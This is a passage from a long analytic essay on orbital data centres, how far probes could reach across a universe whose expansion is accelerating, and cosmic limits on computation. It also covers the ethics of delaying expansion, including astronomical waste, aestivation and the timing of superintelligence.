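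Other estimates point to a similar threshold. Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* puts construction in orbit at $16.3 million per megawatt when launch costs $200 per kilogram, compared with $10 million to $14 million on Earth, both before servers. The orbital figure includes $8 million for the spacecraft, and the rest pays for launching 41 tonnes. With those inputs, orbit would match Earth at a launch price between $50 and $145 per kilogram. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost before computing hardware at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, with launch making up most of the gap. It adds that next-generation hardware may cost $100 per watt. Including that hardware would reduce the cost of the orbital system from more than four times that of the ground system to about one and a half times.

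The most thorough criticism, *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), accepts that the engineering is feasible but concludes that orbit can replace ordinary data centres only if several conditions are met at once. The satellites would need little mass per kilowatt, little traffic with the ground, high utilisation and a long working life, and launch and construction would have to be very cheap. Missing one condition could cancel the benefit of meeting the others. The case is stronger for work that already belongs in orbit. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, gives the example of satellites that collect more data than they can easily send down. It too finds space data centres feasible but not yet competitive on cost.

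Varma argues in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* that rapid progress in chips is a bigger obstacle to orbital data centres than cooling or launch. Computing per watt doubles about every 1.6 years, so a chip bought five years from now should do nearly nine times as much as today's with the same electricity. A ground operator can install the new chip in the existing building, but a satellite's solar panels and radiators have to keep powering and cooling the old ones.

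Parrack and Moorhouse already account for part of this objection in their table, where they write off the entire satellite after five years. But if operators wanted new chips every two and a half years, the cost of panels, radiators and launches in the $100 case would rise from $9.4 billion to nearly $19 billion, while the ground equipment would stay in use.

Their main reply to the economic doubts is that building on Earth gets harder as the industry grows. Many American projects wait up to five years for a grid connection, and one industry tracker counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. A company that can't get power on the ground might accept a higher price in orbit. That is a reasonable argument for some sites, but off-grid solar and gas also avoid the grid queue, and the table shows they are the cheapest option on Earth.

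### The forecast for 2030

Parrack and Moorhouse think orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. If Starship's development stays on track, they expect orbit to become cost-competitive with today's ground data centres within three to five years. Others expect this to take longer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that launch prices will fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. Nishball and colleagues expect cost parity in the late 2030s, though they think some projects could be viable sooner.

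Two scenarios show how uncertain the timing of orbital data centres is. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and 1,095 launches in 2031 carry about 4 gigawatts of capacity into orbit, or 3.7 megawatts per launch. In the fast one, as much as 100 gigawatts is running by the end of 2030, which would take about 27,000 launches at the same capacity per launch. The launch sites are currently approved for 145 Starship flights a year, enough to carry roughly half a gigawatt.

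The forecast assumes that no transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, arrives. The automated industry in Binder's model would break that assumption. It could build rockets and satellites much faster, but it could also build power stations and data centres on Earth faster, so it would not necessarily give orbit an advantage at first. The forecast is therefore of little use for predicting what happens when a Dyson swarm becomes practical.

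### A million satellites and the Sun

About 370,000 satellites of AI1's size would match the 55 billion watts that the world's data centres used in 2025. SpaceX's full constellation of a million would supply 150 billion watts, 2.7 times as much. If the satellites used panels like Starlink's, the panels would have a total area of about 1,200 square kilometres and catch a hundred-thousandth as much sunlight as the Earth does. The constellation's electricity would equal one part in 2.6 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Going from the power used by today's data centres to the Sun's whole output would take 53 doublings, and the constellation would cover 1.4 of them.

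Even that would be hard to maintain. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year. At the same 3.7 megawatts per flight, that would take about 8,200 Starship flights a year, or 22 a day. If 1 per cent of the satellites failed in orbit, there would be 10,000 dead satellites, nearly as many as the 11,000 SpaceX has in orbit now. Ten more doublings by the same method would require a launch every four seconds. Long before then, builders would have to get most of their material from the Moon or asteroids, and the price of a rocket from Earth would no longer be the main cost.

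Launch prices therefore affect when companies start but have little effect on whether a swarm is possible. If SpaceX abandoned the project because electricity on Earth stayed cheaper, the Sun's output and the efficiency of chips would not change. If the project succeeded, it would show that commercial chips can run on sunlight in space for years, which would support premise 2. It would also give engineers practice with large radiators and unattended hardware, but it would not test the hardest part of premise 3, which is making panels and chips out of rock in space.

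The plans provide some evidence for premise 5, since at least one company wants to move computing off the Earth on a large scale and a regulator has agreed to let it begin. But the motive is commercial, and on Parrack and Moorhouse's figures the saving is at most about a fifth. Cheaper batteries or quicker grid connections on the ground could remove it.

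## How much of the galaxy and the universe can be reached

Premise 4 is that machinery can reach the resources. Spacecraft have already visited every planet in the solar system, so the premise is in doubt only for other stars and galaxies. Reaching them depends on how fast a probe can travel, whether it can stop, and whether it still works when it arrives.

### The Milky Way

Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in our galaxy at 250 billion. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. Together the stars emit about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, a hundred billion times the Sun's output.

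The galaxy is about 130,000 light-years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 1.3 million years to cross it. Earlier research cited by Armstrong and Sandberg found that much slower ships could settle the whole disc in 50 million to a billion years, which is at most about a tenth of the galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years.

These distances matter for computing as well as travel. Suppose an AI training run takes a million steps, with the chips exchanging results after each one. In a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a message takes 6.4 minutes to cross the swarm, so the exchanges alone would take twelve years. Across the galaxy, they would take 130 billion years, about nine times the age of the universe.

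Work that splits into independent parts avoids this delay. Computers around each star could run their own population of emulated minds, or search their own share of a long list of possibilities and report only a success. Sandberg and colleagues draw the same distinction for a civilisation that fills a supercluster (a group of galaxy clusters), where a message takes 326 million years to cross. Every region could produce happiness at the same time, but regions would have to wait for messages if each step required an up-to-date picture of the whole civilisation. The galaxy could power a hundred billion times as many operations as the Sun, but it would finish a sequential calculation no sooner than one computer would.

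### Why expansion limits reach

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a collection of about 55 galaxies held together by gravity. All galaxies outside the group are receding because the space in between is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains how this limits travel.

The calculation measures progress on a map of the galaxies as they are spaced today. As space stretches, each light-year on this map becomes a longer journey. The distance that light covers on the map is

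d = c × ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t, set to 1 today. In the long run, a(t) doubles about every 12 billion years. If it did so from now on, light would cover 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, half of that in the 12 billion after, and so on. The sum approaches 17.3 billion light-years and never exceeds it.

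Space is currently expanding at a slightly higher rate, which lowers the limit to 16.5 billion light-years. Ord estimates that a sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Even at light speed, a traveller would need 30 billion years to reach half of them. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years nothing beyond the Local Group will be reachable. The physicist Dan Hooper puts that time at roughly 100 billion years, according to MIT Technology Review's *An advanced civilization could resist the accelerating expansion of the universe* (2018).

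Anyone who wants a reply can use only half the reachable radius, which contains about 2 billion galaxies, because the answer has to travel back through space that is still expanding. Computers further out could work, but their results would never reach home. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity* argues that calculations in causally disconnected regions can't count as parts of one program. Expansion also limits how much stored data can be searched. According to *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, one experiment could access at most 10¹²² bits, but an ordinary computer could search only about 10⁶¹, because most of a larger store would recede out of reach before the search finished.

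All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w is −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and a traveller could still reach only a finite region. Above −1/3, a traveller could eventually reach any galaxy. Below −1, expansion would tear apart galaxies and finally atoms. Ord reported in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1.

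### How many galaxies a probe could reach

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the reach of probes that get one push at launch and then coast. Ord considered travellers that hold their speed, for example by stopping to relaunch along the way. Such a traveller's reach is its speed, as a fraction of light speed, times 16.5 billion light-years. The last two columns of the table use that rule and Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies.

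| Speed, as a share of light speed | Reach if coasting (billion light-years) | Galaxies (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Reach if speed is held (billion light-years) | Galaxies (from Ord's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.2 | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 16.3 | 19 billion |

A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, because more distant galaxies are receding faster. At half of light speed, this halves the distance it can travel and so cuts the volume it can reach by a factor of eight. Most of the remaining difference between the two counts comes from the density of galaxies, which Ord assumes is about twice as high.

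Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation that could sustain only 10 per cent of light speed would reach a thousandth of the galaxies available at light speed. A probe needs about 0.2 per cent of light speed to leave the Milky Way.

### The probes

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a launcher near the Sun sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy. On arrival, each probe brakes, lands on an asteroid, and builds copies of itself and the industry needed to launch them at other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach every star there. The launcher could be a long electromagnetic gun. If it accelerated probes at a million times the Earth's gravity, its barrel would have to be six million kilometres long for them to reach 80 per cent of light speed, so lasers or particle beams may be more practical.

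The replicator, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Storing the instructions would not be hard, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits. But nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that could build an industry from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg use the mass of Freitas's replicator, 500 tonnes, as an upper limit.

Since the launcher supplies the speed, a probe needs fuel only for stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the ratio of its mass before braking, m₀, to its mass afterwards, m₁:

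m₀ / m₁ = exp[ artanh(v/c) × c / u ]

Here v is the speed to be lost and u is the effective exhaust speed, which they estimate at 4 per cent of light speed for a fission rocket. At half of light speed, artanh(v/c) is 0.55, and dividing by 0.04 gives nearly 14. The exponential of that is about a million, so stopping a 30-gram replicator takes about 31 tonnes of rocket, which they round up to 35.

"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time needed to launch probes of the fusion design, which have a mass of 15 tonnes and travel at 80 per cent of light speed. Each probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so sending two to each of 762 million galaxies needs 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If a complete Dyson swarm captures a third of the Sun's energy and the launcher wastes half of that, the launches take 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

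| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

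The design without a rocket would suit only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of space would have removed most of the probe's speed before it arrived.

### Where the design is weakest

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as one of their two most vulnerable assumptions. They assume the fission rocket extracts 90 per cent of the energy in its fuel. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes, a hundred times more, and the launches would take two days instead of half an hour. The 30-gram final mass is also a problem for this engine, because a chain reaction needs roughly a kilogram of uranium even under ideal conditions. If the replicator and what remained of the engine weighed ten kilograms, the launches would take a week. The original plan uses so little of the Sun's energy that there is room for errors of this size. A magnetic sail, which would brake against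 the target galaxy's magnetic field, might replace most of the fuel.

The other vulnerable assumption is the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40.

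With ten times as much dust, R would be about 7 × 10¹⁴, and Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that travel beyond the Local Group would be problematic. But the loss appears smaller under their formula, because ten times the dust over a tenth of the distance gives the same R. Forty probes per galaxy would still be enough out to 1.3 billion light-years, a region with about four million galaxies. *Some studies which could improve our strategic picture* mentions Sandberg's suggestion to reduce the uncertainty by measuring large dust particles in space more precisely.

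The cross-section looks like a more serious difficulty. The calculation sets A at one square centimetre, but 35 tonnes of uranium that narrow would form a rod 18 kilometres long, and it would have to fly end-on for billions of years. Widening the rod to a square metre would multiply the exponent by ten thousand. No number of spare probes could compensate for that, so the rocket would need a shield or have to survive much harder impacts. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield flying ahead of the probe, but don't include one in their design.

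Probes may wear out before they arrive, and extra energy can't solve this. Direct flights to the furthest galaxies take billions of years, and there is no evidence that a machine could survive that long and then rebuild an industry. Launching spare probes protects against random accidents, but not against a material that decays on every probe. Shorter hops would help, and Ord notes that moving between neighbouring groups of galaxies takes only millions of years. Even so, the nearest large cluster, Virgo, is 50 million light-years away, and reaching it at half the speed of light would take 100 million years.

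Reaching the rest of our galaxy is much easier. At a tenth of light speed, a fission rocket needs only about 12 times the mass of its payload to stop. With the same swarm and launcher, sending one 30-gram replicator to each of 250 billion stars would take less than a second of the Sun's output, or about four months of it if each replicator were 500 tonnes. Dust is denser inside the galaxy, but the probes would fly far more slowly and spend at most about a million years in flight.

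### What the reachable matter consists of

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the mass a civilisation could reach at each of the three launch speeds and compared it with the mass of a single supercluster. All masses are in kilograms.

| Type of matter | Supercluster | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets and other solid bodies | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 7.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.001% |
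| Stars | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.8% |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10⁴³ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.02% |
| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.3% |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁴⁹ | 5.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁵¹ | 14% |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ | 1.9 × 10⁵² | 85% |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 2.3 × 10⁵² | 100% |

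The shares are the same in every column because the estimate uses the average density of the universe throughout. A supercluster is denser than average, so the figures in the first column are probably too low.

About 99 per cent of the mass is dark matter or gas between galaxies, and neither looks usable. Nobody knows how to handle dark matter. If the gas were spread evenly through space, there would be about one hydrogen atom in every four or five cubic metres.

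Over its lifetime, a star turns less than a tenth of one per cent of its mass into light. Matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, over eighty times as much. A civilisation that could feed stars to black holes would therefore gain more energy than it would by raising its launch speed from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed.

### Rebuilding the totals

Bostrom's total of 10⁸⁵ operations comes from 10²⁰ stars, each powering 10⁴⁷ operations per second at room temperature for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 32 billion years. An emulated mind running at 10¹⁸ operations per second uses 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a century. The total is therefore enough for about 3 × 10⁵⁷ century-long lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10⁵⁸.

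The number of stars is uncertain. A forum encyclopedia entry by Pablo (2022) gives Bostrom's range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, Arbital gives 4 × 10²⁰, and Ord gives 10²¹ to 10²³. Because most stars are dimmer than the Sun, their combined power is a better input than their number. Ord estimates that all the stars within the 16.5-billion-light-year limit produce 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, equal to the output of 10²⁰ Suns, which supports Bostrom's round number.

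Bostrom also estimated how many people could live on planets. If a tenth of the 10²⁰ stars each had a planet with a billion inhabitants for a billion years, and each person lived a century, there would be 10³⁵ lives. The digital total is 10²³ times larger, mainly because each star would support 10²⁹ emulations instead of a billion people.

The AI chips of 2026 would perform 6 × 10⁷⁶ FLOP with the same starlight. If each mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 2 × 10⁴⁹ lives, nearly nine orders of magnitude fewer than Bostrom's figure.

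Newberry assumes that a digital mind uses 20 watts, like a human brain, which avoids the need to count operations. If 1 per cent of starlight went to such minds, it would support 10⁵⁴ lives within Ord's limit, 10⁴⁵ in the Milky Way and 10³⁰ in the solar system. These totals apply only if expansion happens. Newberry mainly aims to estimate the expected number of lives, which weights each scenario by its probability, and arrives at about 10³⁰. That is hard to reconcile with the scenarios, since even a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁴ lives would add 10⁴⁸ to the expected number. An expected number like this depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to the largest scenario, which has the least evidence behind it.

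### The upper bound

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated the most information that one observer could process in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly light speed, convert all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. The radiation can get back only from matter within half the distance the machines could eventually reach, which is an eighth of the reachable volume. Expansion stretches the returning light and removes seven eighths of its energy on average. The observer therefore receives 1/64 of the energy in the reachable matter. They put this at 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

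The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum natural temperature for the universe, just under 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the energy by this limit gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Leaving the computers where the matter is and sending home only their results would give about a sixth as many, because each distant computer has limited time before it loses contact with home, and its energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. *Computational capacity of the universe* gives a similar figure, 10¹²⁰, for the maximum number of operations that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, counting every physical change as an operation.

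The upper bound is 35 orders of magnitude above Bostrom's total, which is based on 3.8 × 10⁶⁴ joules of starlight. Converting all the matter to energy would provide about a thousand times as much energy, which accounts for three of the 35 orders of magnitude. The other 32 come from running the computers at 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K instead of 300 K. The universe will take more than a trillion years to get that cold, and nobody knows whether hardware could work at such a temperature.

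At room temperature, the total amount of computation depends most on how far probes can travel. Using the whole galaxy instead of only the Sun multiplies the available power by 10¹¹, and slow probes would be enough to reach it. Expanding from the galaxy to everything within Ord's limit multiplies the power by another 10⁹, but requires machines that still work after billions of years. If no machine can last that long and shorter hops also fail, Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations falls to about 10⁷⁶.

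## What is lost or gained by waiting

Bostrom assumes that expansion starts now in his estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations. Starting later would leave less energy and matter to use, because stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light, and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Waiting may also help, because people could use the time to make expansion safer, and an ideal computer can do more operations per joule as the universe cools.

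### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) measures the cost of delay in human lives. The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our own galaxy.

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. Each star could power 10⁴² operations per second.
3. A human mind needs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
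4. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

The loss is smaller without digital minds. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, a few hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

Taken alone, these figures suggest that a utilitarian should put faster technology ahead of almost everything else. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because delay is not the only way to lose the resources. An existential catastrophe, one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripples its prospects, would lose all of them. The expected value of expansion is roughly

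p × V × (1 − D/T)

where p is the chance of surviving to expand, V is the value of starting today, D is the delay and T is how long the resources last. If the delay raises the chance of survival by Δp, to p′, the longest delay worth accepting is

D = T × Δp / p′

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δp is one percentage point, D is at least 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If the chance of survival after the improvement is only 50 per cent, D is 20 million years.

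The number of lives at stake doesn't affect this comparison. A one-second delay loses the same fraction of the total, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, whether that fraction amounts to 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. Any larger improvement in the odds of survival therefore justifies the delay.

### Objections to the moral premises

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thinks weaker assumptions would be enough. For example, if only one component of value adds up this way, that component could still produce an astronomical total.

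The conclusion is more sensitive to the premise about time. Suppose someone values each year 1 per cent less than the year before. All future years together are then worth about 100 times the first, so a year's delay loses 1 per cent of the total value, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of one year instead of ten million. At the same rate, 10³⁸ lives lived 9,000 years from now would count for less than one life today, and probes would need millions of years to reach most of the supercluster. Defenders of the premise reply that economists have good reason to discount commodities but not well-being itself, an argument that Sandberg and colleagues also use.

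People who hold a person-affecting view reject the argument at an earlier step, because they count only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone who never comes into being because of a delay is no worse off, so the 10²⁹ lives per second are not a loss to anyone. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, if nobody alive today will ever use the resources of space, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts about 40 years from the average person's life. Preventing it would be very important, but it would compete with work on poverty and disease. If life extension might let some living people benefit from expansion, they need both safety and speed, because they could die of old age before it happens.

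Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting view to AI far more capable than humans. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that a successful launch of such an AI led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would be 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

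(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom's models also include the option of waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years. With an average of 40 years of life left, about 2.5 per cent of people alive today die in each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

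The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls the position abhorrent. On the paper's forum version, one commenter complained that its calculations assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems. A reply in the same thread defended the person-affecting view as one component of a wider ethical position. That defence is reasonable, but it means the 97 per cent figure can't settle policy, because someone who gives even modest weight to future generations would accept far less risk.

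### Galaxies and starlight

The radius of the reachable universe, 16.5 billion light-years, shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3 / (16.5 billion), or about one part in 5 billion. Ord estimates the loss at three galaxies a year.

The boundary's location is fairly well established. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article, and Ord both place it at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light reaching us from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

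| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | One part in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 1% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

These percentages hardly depend on the probes' speed, as long as it exceeds 2 per cent of light speed. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste". A small improvement in the probes could make up for a very long wait. If engineers raised a probe's sustained speed from 50 to 51 per cent of light speed, the reachable volume would grow by 6 per cent, enough to offset roughly 300 million years of delay.

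Unused starlight is a smaller loss. The Sun radiates 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough to supply humanity at its present rate of energy use for 19 trillion years, and nearly all of it escapes. But the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so one year's light is about a ten-billionth of the total. Most stars are smaller and burn more slowly, so they lose an even smaller fraction each year.

Even that fraction overstates the loss for a civilisation that could feed the Sun's matter to a black hole, which would yield over eighty times as much energy as sunlight. A year of wasted sunlight would then be about one part in 800 billion of its energy supply.

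### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources and then leave most of them unused for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals through a hot season, and propose it as a reason other civilisations might be hard to see.

1. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits, to correct errors and to prepare new memory.
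2. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat (the Landauer limit).
3. The coldest thing that can absorb heat on a large scale will be the cosmic background radiation. It is now at 2.7 K, and its temperature halves each time space doubles in scale.
4. In the long run, space doubles in scale every 12 billion years, so a stored joule can erase twice as many bits after each such period.
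5. The cooling stops at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion itself produces a faint radiation at that temperature.

Dividing 2.7 by 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ gives a multiplier of 10³⁰. Reaching it takes about a hundred doublings, or 1.2 trillion years at the long-run rate, close to the 1.4 trillion that Sandberg and colleagues give. By then, the mass of the Earth, fully converted to energy, could power more computation than the observable universe could today.

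The temperature floor also gives the civilisation a reason to stop waiting. Without it, waiting another 12 billion years would always double the amount of computation possible, so a civilisation that always waited for the next doubling would never compute anything.

A working machine would gain much less than a factor of 10³⁰, because its waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster that uses up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, in case protons decay after that. It would draw 5.7 × 10²¹ watts and settle at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. Running more slowly would allow lower temperatures, but below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable. At the lowest temperature the sky will reach, the machine would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate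 the heat from erasing a single bit.

| Operating temperature | What sets it | Erasures per joule, compared with 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | Using all the fuel within 10³³ years | 360,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | Errors from tunnelling overtake errors from heat | 270 million times |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | Radiation from the accelerating expansion | 10³⁰ times |

Waiting also requires the stockpile to be extraordinarily secure. A doubling every 12 billion years is a gain of one part in 17 billion a year. If the yearly chance of losing the stockpile to decay, theft or a change of goals is higher than that, using the energy now gives a better expected result. Sandberg and colleagues think a mature civilisation would face few such risks, but nobody has evidence that an institution or a machine could be that reliable.

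A civilisation's best plan is to expand early to acquire matter, then wait to use it until the universe is cooler. Each year of waiting brings a gain of one part in 17 billion from cooling, but the number of reachable galaxies falls by one part in 5 billion. After 150 billion years, the civilisation could collect nothing outside its own group of galaxies.

Such a civilisation could also move matter closer together before cosmic expansion separated it. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could gather about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster, but doing so would use up more than nine tenths of the reachable mass. The yield would be about a hundred times lower if dark matter and thin gas can't serve as fuel. The civilisation would also leave automated guards to stop latecomers from using the stockpile.

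Sandberg and colleagues think a sleeping civilisation could let the stars burn in the meantime, because starlight carries away so little of their mass. A commenter on a forum post about their paper objected that even a tiny fraction of a galaxy is an enormous amount to waste. One of the paper's authors conceded much of this in *Hidden universal expansion*, writing that the civilisation should still have machines collecting gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies.

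### The reply: heat doesn't have to go into the sky

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) disputes the third step. The entropy from an erased bit can go into any object that has less entropy than its energy allows, and the universe is full of such objects.

Two kilograms of water can illustrate the point. One is at 80 °C and the other at 20 °C. A heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the resulting entropy into the cooler water. The process stops when both kilograms reach 50 °C. By then, the water's entropy has risen by 36 joules per kelvin, enough to absorb about 4 × 10²⁴ erased bits. No heat has left the water, so the temperature of the sky made no difference. In general, the number of bits is

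N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the matter now and S_max is the most it could have with the same energy. Waiting for a colder sky doesn't increase N.

Once a civilisation has evened out all such differences, the only one left is between its warm matter and the sky. Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting allows more computation at this stage. By their formula, the two kilograms at 50 °C could power about 10²⁹ further erasures with today's sky as the heat sink, and 10⁵⁹ with the sky at its coldest. These are ideal limits, and the second ignores the practical difficulties of working at such temperatures. Most of the computation could therefore still come at the end, but the civilisation would have no reason to stay idle until then, because it could use the first 4 × 10²⁴ erasures immediately without reducing the later total.

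This works only if the waste heat stays in matter that the civilisation controls. A Dyson swarm radiates its heat into space, which loses the later gain on that energy. Light from a star that nobody can put out is an exception, because the energy would escape anyway and using it on its way out loses nothing.

The reply also strengthens the case for expanding early. A civilisation could use a little insulating material to enclose some of the background radiation, giving it another place to put entropy. Even cold, inert matter would then be useful as container walls. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting brings no advantage until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference in that matter.

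Sandberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They accept that bits could be erased by using up an ordered store of something other than energy, but assume that making such a store takes work unless it occurs naturally. Universe Today's *Maybe the Aliens Aren't Hiding, they're Sleeping* quotes Sandberg's view that waiting is best "unless there is some magical energy source or entropy sink". Bennett and colleagues answer that ordinary matter out of equilibrium is such a sink, and they seem right on this point.

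A better defence of waiting is that no insulation is perfect, so stored heat leaks. The energy that escapes from warm matter into today's sky could have erased far more bits later. Bennett and colleagues say their model leaves out the limits of insulation. They also warn that the background radiation within reach may contain too few photons to act as an endless heat sink, which would undermine both arguments. Ord, writing after this exchange, treats the gain from waiting only as an upper bound.

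### How fast to expand

The table compares the views by showing how much would be lost in a ten-year delay, and how much the delay would have to improve the chance of success to be worthwhile. It uses the yearly rates above. The 0.1 per cent risk in the second row is only an illustration.

| View | Value lost in ten years | Relative rise in the chance of success that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
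| All future lives count equally | 3 parts in a billion | 3 parts in a billion |
| The same, with a 0.1% yearly risk of some other fatal catastrophe during the wait | 1% | 1% |
| The same as the first row, but with the future discounted at 3% a year | 26% | 35% |
| Only people alive today count | 22% | 28% |

The second row shows a gap in the simple argument for safety over speed, because waiting loses almost nothing only if the world is safe in the meantime. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch superintelligence is when safety stops improving faster than background risk accumulates. Even a small background risk would far outweigh the loss of three galaxies a year.

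The last row gives a reason to hurry with medicine, but hardly any reason to hurry into space. The Sun's output, divided equally among everyone alive, would give each person 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. Existing people would need other galaxies only if their well-being kept rising with resources far beyond that. Bostrom observed in 2003 that great wealth doesn't seem to make people dramatically better off today, though future technology might allow better uses for it.

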